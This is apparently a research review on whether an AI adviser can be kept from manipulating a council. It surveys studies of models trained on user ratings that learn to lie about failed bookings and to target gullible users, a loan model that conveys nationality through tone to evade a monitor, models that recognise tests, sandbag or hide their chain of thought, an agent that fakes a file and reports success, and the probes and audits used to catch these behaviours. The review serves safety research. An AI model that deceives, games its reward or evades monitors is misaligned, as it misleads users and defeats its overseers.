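How much similar wrong answers harm a majority vote also depends on how often models are wrong on the same question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting with 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

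Checking a model's confidence may not reveal these mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. The models shared some wrong answers that each gave consistently when asked repeatedly. The sample was tiny, and a few questions may have been faulty. Faulty or unusually tricky questions could also explain part of the agreement in the larger studies.

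All of this concerns honest mistakes, but the council is also worried about steering. Two models can share a misconception about Colombian law without favouring the same outcome. Still, the likely causes of shared mistakes, such as similar data and training methods, could plausibly also produce shared aims. Nobody has measured how often advisers from different companies would steer people the same way.

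Some evidence also supports using a variety of judges. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss a debate before giving a verdict. On seven-member panels made of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. On panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent, and discussion made the verdicts more accurate. The judges on the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. The case for diversity is therefore strongest for a group like the council, but diversity is also hardest to arrange there because all twelve members have spent a year talking to the same adviser.

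### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all these trials used questions with known right answers, because researchers need them to measure accuracy, but the council's moral questions may not have such answers.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, so it could measure who won the debates but not whether the judge had become wiser. It mainly found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for a position that matches the views they expressed beforehand. This suggests a problem with trials whose questions have right answers. Developers train models to be truthful, so a model assigned a false answer may argue for it badly, which makes it easier for the right answer to win. An adviser whose training had left it with a mistaken moral view would not have this handicap when arguing for that view.

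The trials also assigned the false answers more or less arbitrarily, so, as Carro and colleagues point out, the results concern typical claims rather than the worst ones a debater could find. An adviser aiming for a launch could look for the few false claims on which people are most likely to misjudge a debate, and it might find them after studying the members through a year of conversation.

Without an answer key, the council would also have trouble telling whether its advisers were independent. Researchers found the shared mistakes about Colombian law by comparing the models' answers with the correct ones. If three advisers had learned the same moral blind spot from the same human writing, the council would see three capable systems agreeing about what the settlers owe their descendants and would probably find that reassuring.

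## Tests of training AI systems not to manipulate

If advisers from different companies can share aims as well as mistakes, a council gains more from one adviser that doesn't manipulate people than from several that might. Developers try to train advisers not to manipulate people, but the same training can unintentionally teach them to do so.

### How rewarding approval teaches manipulation

Developers often improve a chatbot by collecting ratings of its answers and training it to make highly rated answers more likely. Many of these ratings come from paid annotators, but users provide them for free by clicking thumbs up or down. Because the training depends only on the rating, it reinforces answers that earn a thumbs up by hiding a failure from the user as well as those that earn it by solving his problem.

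Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small Llama model that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on ratings from simulated users it had talked to. In one setting, the user wanted to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use, and it learned to encourage them to give in because they rated encouragement highly.

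Most real users would probably not reward that, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2 per cent did. The model learned to identify those users from descriptions of their characters, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. It encouraged their harmful plans and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. An adviser trained this way could manipulate one member of a twelve-person council while giving the other eleven no reason to complain about how it treated them.

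Williams and colleagues tried two fixes for the harmful behaviour. First, they added examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Second, they had another AI remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and began talking users out of their bookings, which is harder to detect.

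Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect the problem, as the model that had learned to target 2 per cent of users scored about the same as before training. When the researchers let a model trained with users of whom 10 per cent were susceptible write out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so someone searching that reasoning for malicious plans would usually have found none.

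These experiments used simulated users and models that are small by current standards. Training over conversations of up to ten turns was also too unstable to make the models more harmful, so the results don't show that a model would learn a year-long campaign of manipulation. But the mechanism doesn't depend on simulation. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the people who checked their answers to factual and coding questions. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports that misalignment emerges when models compete for audiences. Flattery has also appeared in released products.

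### Written principles

One remedy is to write down how the system should behave and train it to comply. People or other AI systems can compare its answers with the text and reward those that fit. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out principles for Claude models, including honesty and not manipulating people. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, lists avoiding "steering users with an agenda" among its aims.

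When an AI system is trained on written principles, a flattering answer can score lower even if it wins approval, but only if the person or system grading it recognises that it breaches the principles. One of the filters that Williams and colleagues tried applied written principles, and it did not clearly outperform the others.

Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules because judgment can adapt to new situations, but acknowledges that this makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. It thinks firm rules make most sense when errors would have severe consequences, when individual judgment may not be robust, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. An error in an irreversible launch would have severe consequences, so the council might want a firm rule such as "list every charter study you have". A clerk with access to the adviser's files could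 check compliance with that rule, but could not check "never exploit a member's weaknesses" in the same way. However, the firm rule covers only charter studies, so the adviser could still be selective about everything else.

The council would also need to know who else can change the rules. OpenAI describes most of the Model Spec as guidelines that developers and users can override. This makes sense for a product with many uses, but if another company had configured the council's adviser, the council would have to find out what that company had changed.

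### Giving no credit for changing the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive to manipulate without needing to recognise manipulation. They mark part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. The system may affect the delicate part, but training does not reward it for anything it gains by doing so.

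In the simplest example, a software agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him. Under a path-specific objective, training scores the short path as if he were still standing there. The short path then earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If he falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

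For an adviser, the delicate part could be a council member's values. Suppose the adviser's reward is her rating of the charter it recommends. She would now rate a cautious charter 6 and a reckless one 3, but after a month of pressure she would rate the reckless one 9. Ordinary training favours pressuring her, because the adviser then earns 9 instead of 6. A path-specific objective uses *U*(*a*, *Z*₀), the rating that would result if the adviser did *a* but she had the values *Z*₀, which are those she would have had if it had followed some harmless default. The reckless charter then scores 3 and the cautious one 6, so training favours recommending the cautious one.

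Calculating *Z*₀ requires predicting how her values would have developed without the pressure. Experiments alone can't reveal this for effects that build up over several steps, so developers need a simulation or extra assumptions. Such a prediction is manageable for a person on a path but difficult for a year of moral reflection.

The method also doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulated recommendation system whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. It slowed the drift in users' tastes without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, but it didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. The method is therefore safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm, and Wei Dai worried that well-intentioned advisers could do harm through such influence.

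A further problem is that the council wants the adviser to change its members' minds. If training treats all their beliefs as delicate, it doesn't reward the adviser for teaching them anything. If training protects only their values, it can still reward the adviser for a selective briefing about charters, which works through their beliefs. Protecting their values is also hard, because the council is using the adviser to work out what they are.

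### Approving steps instead of outcomes

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its immediate reward and the rewards that follow. An adviser rewarded for the council's final vote could therefore learn that a casual remark in March tends to produce a yes in December, even if nobody understands why. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training only on each step's immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful the step looks for the future. The December vote then has no effect on whether the adviser learns to make the March remark.

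Researchers tested a training method called MONA on a Gemini model that handled loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. In one case, it described a teacher's finances more doubtfully if she was English than if she was Welsh. The monitor almost never penalised this. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its accuracy.

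A fact-checker reading the adviser's briefings would have the same trouble as that monitor, so it is encouraging that MONA worked without anyone detecting the code. But it worked only while the overseer judged the step itself. When the researchers instead based approval on what a fixed copy of the model later decided, the code came back.

A drawback of MONA is that a system trained with it won't learn good strategies that its overseers can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players found baffling during a match and later recognised as brilliant. For that reason, they do not recommend the method for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited. A council might accept a less brilliant adviser if people can follow its plans.

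MONA also does not prevent manipulation that succeeds in a single step. The system still has an incentive to make each step look good to the overseer, and a flattering answer can still win approval. Human judgment is again the weak point, as expected from the argument against structural safeguards. But overseers can judge the system's steps before the council meets the adviser, and an overseer who spends a month on a message is much harder to fool than a council member who reads it quickly. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an entire research project could go into judging one kind of step.

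### Willingness to persuade on request

Developers also need to measure whether any of this training works. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAR AI's test, in which a model is told to persuade a user, played by a second AI, of a given claim. The 600 claims range from "Cake is better than pie" to encouragement of kidnapping. A third AI judges whether the model tried to persuade, not whether it succeeded, so the researchers never have to expose a real person to terrorist recruitment.

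In August 2025, many leading models complied with harmful requests, and even the cautious Claude 4 Opus did so in about 30 per cent of the worst cases. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), which has the latest figures, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10 per cent of the clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro did so on about 90 per cent at its low reasoning setting and about 25 per cent at its high one. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so on 35 per cent.

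Training can almost eliminate a clearly defined kind of harmful persuasion, but the improvement may not carry over to the next version. Rates for successive Gemini Pro releases rose and fell over the year with no overall trend. A council that tested its adviser in January would have to test it again after every update.

The low rates also apply only to the most obvious harms. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused just 15 to 20 per cent of requests to promote conspiracy theories or undermine human control of AI. The test also measures whether a model complies when someone openly asks it to persuade, whereas the council fears an adviser that steers its members without being asked. No developer would train a model to avoid a legitimate topic like launching settlement ships.

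### Manipulative tactics and their success

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The participants considered public policies, investments or food supplements. About a third read one-sided information cards. Another third talked to an AI with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The rest talked to an AI that had a hidden goal but no such instructions and was not supposed to deceive anyone.

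In the policy studies, another AI checked every response for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of responses with the instructions and in 8.8 per cent without them. The AI being tested still had a hidden goal without the instructions, so the lower figure isn't the rate for an ordinary assistant. That condition is closer to the case that worries the council, in which an adviser favours an outcome but has no explicit orders to manipulate.

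The extra tactics made surprisingly little difference. On policy questions, both versions of the AI generally changed people's minds more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The instructions helped on some measures in the finance and health studies. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while disparaging other groups was associated with more change in beliefs. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

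If the frequency of tactics doesn't predict success, training that removes them may leave much of the influence in place. None of the eight tactics covers a selective but accurate briefing. The adviser that described eight favourable charter studies and left out the rest could score zero on this test and still have persuaded the council.

Results also varied by subject and country. The AI influenced people most on investments and least on supplements, and people in India usually responded differently from people in Britain and the United States. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which compares several models across different environments, reaches a similar conclusion. An adviser's clean record on financial questions is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave when discussing the launch.

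### Whether the training lasts

A trained disposition could fade during a long conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models take opposite sides in debates about moral dilemmas and whether to grant questionable requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position 54.7 per cent of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9 per cent. GPT-5 did so 72.7 per cent of the time when the other model used facts and evidence to persuade it. Reading long political texts changed Grok 4's answers to 27.2 per cent of political questions.

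Changing position after hearing a good argument isn't a fault, and Geng and colleagues did not test whether the models became more manipulative. But a council that chose its adviser for its values would want those values to last through more than ten rounds of debate. The models' stated views shifted early on, while their behavior on tasks kept changing as conversations grew longer. So asking the adviser about its principles every month might not reveal a change in its conduct. The council could start each session with a blank conversation, but the adviser would then forget everything the members had told it.

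Further training can more thoroughly remove a model's disposition against manipulation. After Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on harmful examples, it almost never refused to persuade people of clearly harmful claims. The council would therefore have to control who can modify its adviser.

#### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave well only when it recognises a test. Tests often contain clues, such as invented company names or a temptation that is a little too convenient, and a model can respond to these without having a plan. The model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to distinguish two kinds of users because they approved of different behaviour. Training could teach a model to distinguish examiners from ordinary users in the same way, if it rewarded good behaviour mainly in conversations with examiners.

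One simple check is to vary whether the prompt describes the situation as a test or as real use. *Cui Bono*, a forum study, did this with GPT-4o, using ten benign and ten dangerous scenarios about AI safety research. It looked for steering toward choices that favoured AI over safety, and its title describes what it found as "non-deceptive". The evidence is weak because the model is old, the sample is small, and a model that responds to subtler clues may ignore a label. A better test would replay real consultations, with their owners' permission, to leave few clues that it was a test.

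### How much clean tests can prove

Suppose the council's adviser passes 10,000 independent tests without a single case of manipulation. If its true rate of manipulation is *p*, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.03 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the tests therefore rule out only rates above about 0.03 per cent, or 300 cases in every million consultations. In general, *n* tests without a failure rule out only rates above about 3/*n*, so the council would need about three million such tests to get the limit down to one case in a million.

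That calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the examiners always recognise manipulation. The limit gets much weaker if either assumption fails.

| What is wrong with the 10,000 clean tests | Rate they can't rule out | Cases per million consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03% | 300 |
| Examiners miss half of all manipulation | 0.06% | 600 |
| They leave out the 2% of users whom the adviser targets | 2% | 20,000 |
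| The adviser recognises 99 tests in 100 and behaves well in those | 3% | 30,000 |
| Examiners miss 99% of manipulation | 3% | 30,000 |
| The adviser recognises every test | No limit | No limit |

More tests of the same kind would help with some of these problems. A hundred times as many would make up for examiners who miss 99 per cent of manipulation, if their misses are random. But if examiners always miss selective briefings, no number of tests will reveal one. More tests also would not help with users who never take part or with an adviser that recognises every test.

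Even in the best case in the table, a rate of 0.03 per cent, the adviser would probably manipulate a council member at least once a year. If twelve members each consult it on 300 days, they hold 3,600 consultations in the year, and the chance that at least one is manipulative is about 66 per cent. A single lapse on an ordinary day might not matter, but the rate doesn't show when a lapse occurs. An adviser that manipulated someone only once in 3,600 consultations would also have a rate of about 0.03 per cent, even if that person was the deciding member on the night before the vote.

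## Studies that read an adviser's intentions from its internals

Behavioural tests can miss a lot, so some researchers study the computation that produces the adviser's words. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers before it picks each word. Anyone with a copy of the model can record the activations, even while the adviser is giving a real briefing.

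The argument against structural safeguards might not apply to reading an adviser's internals, because activations are a by-product of the adviser's computation and ordinarily nothing in training rewards a model for making them persuasive. The members might see only an alarm, which a fixed formula triggers at a threshold people chose before the first briefing. Somebody must still judge whether the formula detects manipulation, but they can do that without talking to the adviser.

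The council would need access to the model's internals. Most of this research uses models that anyone can download, but a council that rented its adviser from a company would have to trust the company to run the detector properly.

### Probes that detect lies

To build a probe, researchers record a model's activations in examples where it is honest and examples where it is deceptive. They then fit a weight to each number in the activations. The weighted sum is the probe's score, and a high score suggests deception. Finally, they run the probe on harmless conversations and set the score threshold so that it flags only a small share of them, such as 1 per cent.

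Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported the best-known result in 2025. They trained a probe on simple factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, and said it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to reproduce this at the UK's AI Security Institute. They found that the published code did not set the threshold as the original paper described, and that the probe caught 73.2 per cent once they corrected it.

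Those models lied because a prompt led them to, but an adviser that favours a launch would probably have acquired its aim in training. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to hide something. One treated every user as a woman. It used the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Goldowsky-Dill's method had a median accuracy of 85 per cent on prompted lies, giving lies and honest answers equal weight. On the 13 trained models it fell to 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. A probe that read a model's activations while the model answered "did you lie?" reached 65 per cent.

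Newer probes seem to have overcome much of this failure. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts and trained larger probes that combine information from many words and layers. They then tested the probes on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one was lying, and nobody could have told which by reading the denials. With the written reasoning removed, the best probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report that their probes work well in the setting where Cooney's failed.

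The improvement makes sense if deception has no single signature inside a model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo and Yoo (2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in the activations that carried information about deception, depending on the model. But most of the training transcripts were artificial and researchers had planted the hidden goals, so a goal that arose by accident might look different.

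### What a probe has learned to detect

A probe can score well by tracking something that merely accompanied lying in its training examples. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on cases where true answers lack the features that usually accompany them. In one case, a model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The wrong answer "[11]" follows the formatting instruction, while the right answer "(13)" doesn't. On a large Llama model, all but one of the probes did worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones in such cases, apparently because they had learned to treat following instructions as a sign of honesty.

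*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) similarly found that when a model was told to lie but gave the right answer, the probes flagged the answer as reliably as a real lie. The model gave the right answer in 29 to 41 per cent of the cases where it was told to lie. The probes may have detected a failed attempt to deceive, or just the instruction. If they detected only the instruction, they would be useless against an adviser whose aim to deceive came from training.

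Better training data can fix a probe's known confusions. Kumar's probes failed when models wrote like pirates or poets. After training on a few styles, they recovered almost completely, even on styles left out of the training. von Klinski and colleagues built a probe from examples that set truth against obedience, and it passed all their tests. Confusions that nobody has identified are harder to fix. On one model, an older probe passed the three tests for known confusions almost perfectly but still ranked false answers above true ones when the model was playing a character such as a flat-earther.

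#### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described a deeper version of this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. An adviser's internals may contain information that its answers leave out, for example that a charter will probably decay. The goal is to train a readout that reports this information truthfully.

Suppose researchers train a readout on 1,000 settlement questions that people can already answer. A readout of what the model represents as true would get them all right, but so would a readout of what a well-informed person would believe. The two differ only on questions that people would get wrong, and those are the questions the council most needs help with. If 20 of the researchers' own answers are mistaken, training favours the second readout, because it matches all 1,000 answers and the first matches only 980.

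Von Klinski and colleagues tested a simple version of this confusion. They told a model to play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling it whether to say so. Several probes followed the truth perfectly, but others did only slightly better than chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses a related ambiguity, in which a readout could track either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output. The successful probes are encouraging, but researchers could identify them only because they knew what 7 × 6 is, and nobody has an equivalent way to check whether a charter will last a thousand years.

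Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples of strategic deception they can label with confidence. They discuss the loan model that learned to convey nationality through its tone. The model might have planned to fool the monitor, or it might have acquired a reflex, as a stick insect misleads predators without planning to.

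Cooney and colleagues describe a related circularity. To show that a test model is lying, researchers must first establish what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. The resulting test sets contain only lies that some method can catch, so they would leave out any that an adviser could hide from every current method.

### Reading unspoken concepts

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. Other methods list whatever concepts are active, so they could reveal an aim that nobody suspected. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into a small number of "features", each of which tends to correspond to a recognisable topic or idea.

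Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For every word in a model's vocabulary, they measured how a small change in the model's activations would affect its chance of producing that word, immediately or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 sample texts. At a given moment in a conversation, the lens gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

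In safety tests, the lens detected "leverage" and "manipulation" even when the model's output didn't state such thoughts. It detected "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. It also detected "fake" and "fictional" when a model was apparently treating a situation as a test, and suppressing these representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. This partly addresses the problem of an adviser that recognises tests, because examiners could look for signs of recognition, suppress them, and see whether the adviser's behaviour changes.

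The lens might also help detect manipulation by true statements, because a word like "manipulation" can be active while every sentence is accurate. This could expose an adviser preparing the briefing on eight favourable charter studies. But the model that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and a lens applied to such a model might show only "help" and "support".

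Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. So finding "trick" in the readings is a good reason to investigate, but not finding it is only weak evidence that the adviser is honest.

### Audits that search for a planted aim

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a secret aim and challenge others to find it. For one such game in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to refuse to admit this. Three of four teams found the aim.

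Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. These included steering conversations toward emotional attachment and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

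The investigator found the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time through ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read internals sometimes helped, but did worse. On one set of models with a bias against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8, while a prompting tool raised it to 15. On models with the stronger training against confession, tools that read internals were on average slightly worse than ordinary conversation, partly because noisy results can mislead an investigator.

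The most successful tools still use output that the model did not write for its usual reader. One tool made the model write the user's next message. With this tool, a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to the bias.

A clean audit of the council's adviser would be only moderately reassuring. Suppose the members think there is a 50 per cent chance that it has a hidden aim, and that the audit never reports one that isn't there. If an audit finds hidden aims 58 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers their estimate to about 30 per cent. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent. At that rate, a clean result would lower the members' estimate only to about 44 per cent. A real audit would also be harder to interpret, because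 nobody would already know which of the investigator's ten guesses was right.

### Reading the written chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is much easier to read than activations. In Cooney and colleagues' trials, an AI judge that read the chain of thought reached 82 per cent accuracy on the models trained to lie, well above any probe they tried. But they had trained those models on examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so the comparison favoured the judge.

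The chain of thought is also weaker evidence in principle, because it is an output. The same training that shapes a model's answers can shape its written reasoning, and persuasive reasoning can mislead whoever reads it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent for controlling its chain of thought, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol.

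These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In wider tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and the company found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text. A model can therefore behave better while becoming harder to check. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

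Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped design, in which a model can pass its activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. Several safety experts told the magazine they feared other companies would take this further, until no human could follow a model's reasoning steps. If more of the reasoning moves into the activations, probes and lenses may become the only way to examine it.

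### How often an alarm would be right

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is manipulative, and a detector catches 95 per cent of manipulative answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Out of a million answers, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 manipulative ones and wrongly flag 9,990 of the other 999,000. Only about 9 per cent of its 10,940 alarms would be right.

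Researchers often report how reliably a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer above a randomly chosen honest one, but a probe that does this well can still miss most deception when false alarms are limited. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, report a probe that scored the deceptive answer higher 97.9 per cent of the time but caught only 18.9 per cent of cases when they limited false alarms to 1 per cent. The table applies some of the published rates to the same million answers, on the generous assumption that a detector would catch manipulation as often as it caught deception in its own trial.

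| Detector | Manipulative answers caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe, corrected | 732 | 9,990 | 7% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden-goal denials | 940 | 29,970 | 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 189 | 9,990 | 2% |

If an alarm required two detectors like the one in the worked example to flag the same answer, about 90 per cent of alarms would be right, provided the detectors made their mistakes independently. If the detectors were trained on similar data, their mistakes would probably be correlated.

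How much false alarms matter depends on what people do about them. A company with a billion conversations couldn't investigate every alarm. The council's 3,600 consultations a year, with one answer each, would produce about 39 alarms, three or four of them genuine. A small team could investigate every alarm, but it would have to decide which answers were manipulative, and a persuasive adviser could mislead the team too.

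The council could avoid that judgment by discarding every flagged answer automatically. With the detector in the worked example, it would lose 1 per cent of its honest advice, and the share of manipulative answers among the rest would fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. A flag would be right only 9 per cent of the time, which may be enough to justify ignoring one answer even though it is poor grounds for accusing the adviser.

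This works less well if the false alarms have a pattern. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a probe that flagged harmless fiction, as well as a truthful answer to an airline executive who asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. The researchers suspect that the probe classified telling the truth as deceptive in a role where lying would have protected the organisation. A detector with that flaw might discard the adviser's most useful warnings, such as an admission that its own developer had tested the ships badly.

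### Steering that leaves no lie to detect

Hollinsworth and colleagues say they do not try to detect misleading but true statements, so the accurate but selective charter briefing might pass their probe every time.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to this problem by separating outright falsehood from evasive wording and from concealment, which means leaving an important known fact out of a report that implies it is complete. They check what AI agents tell users against a record of what the agents saw and did. In one deception that the record revealed, an agent couldn't open a return label that a user wanted forwarded to a friend. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that, and reported success.

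A similar record of everything the council's adviser reads would show a clerk which charter studies the adviser had left out of its summary. But every useful summary leaves things out, and someone has to decide which omissions matter. A probe for concealment could flag suspicious omissions, though Zhang and colleagues found so few real cases of concealment that they had to add artificial ones to train their probe.

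People may also need AI to interpret what these methods find. An AI investigator ran the audits in *AuditBench*, a second AI judged whether its guesses were right, and Hollinsworth and colleagues relied on AI judges to check their training labels. A helper AI that shared the adviser's aim could label the adviser's manipulation as honest. The council could reduce this risk by using weaker helpers from other developers and asking people to check a random sample of the labels. A person can follow the arithmetic of a simple probe, but the best new probes are small neural networks that need some interpretation themselves.

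Developers may also be tempted to use a good detector in training, but this can teach the model to evade the detector rather than to be honest. The council would therefore want at least one detector that was not used to build its adviser.

Even a perfect readout of the adviser's intentions would find nothing to report if it passed on a wrong moral argument in good faith.

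## Observations of AI advisers in ordinary use

Millions of people already consult AI advisers about their own lives, and records of that use cover much that experiments leave out. Someone deciding whether to end a marriage has more at stake than an experiment participant trying to win a quiz prize, and she may return to the same chatbot every night for months. But if her life gets worse, researchers can't tell from the records whether the chatbot contributed unless they have a comparison group. The chatbot's developer also usually owns the full record and decides what to publish.

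### Conversations that could distort a user's judgment

The largest study of this kind comes mainly from Anthropic, Claude's developer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for ones that could give people false beliefs, replace their value judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

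To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human grader's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

The grades measure only the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what someone really values. Leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected would count as mild, and confirming a user's belief in a government plot would count as severe. The researchers separately looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

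| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

These averages include much routine work. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5 per cent of those about society and culture and less than 1 per cent of those about software development. At a rate of 5 per cent, 180 of the council's 3,600 yearly consultations would have such potential. Council members might be more careful than someone in a personal crisis. But regularly asking an AI for value judgments is one of the grounds for a moderate grade, and the council hired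 its adviser partly to help with those judgments.

Anthropic stresses that Claude was generally not pushing people in a particular direction. Users asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and Claude gave them a verdict. When it distorted their beliefs, it usually agreed with what they already suspected and rarely invented anything. The study therefore provides little evidence about an adviser that has its own preferred outcome. The grader also assessed each conversation in isolation, so it would probably not have flagged the selective briefing on charters.

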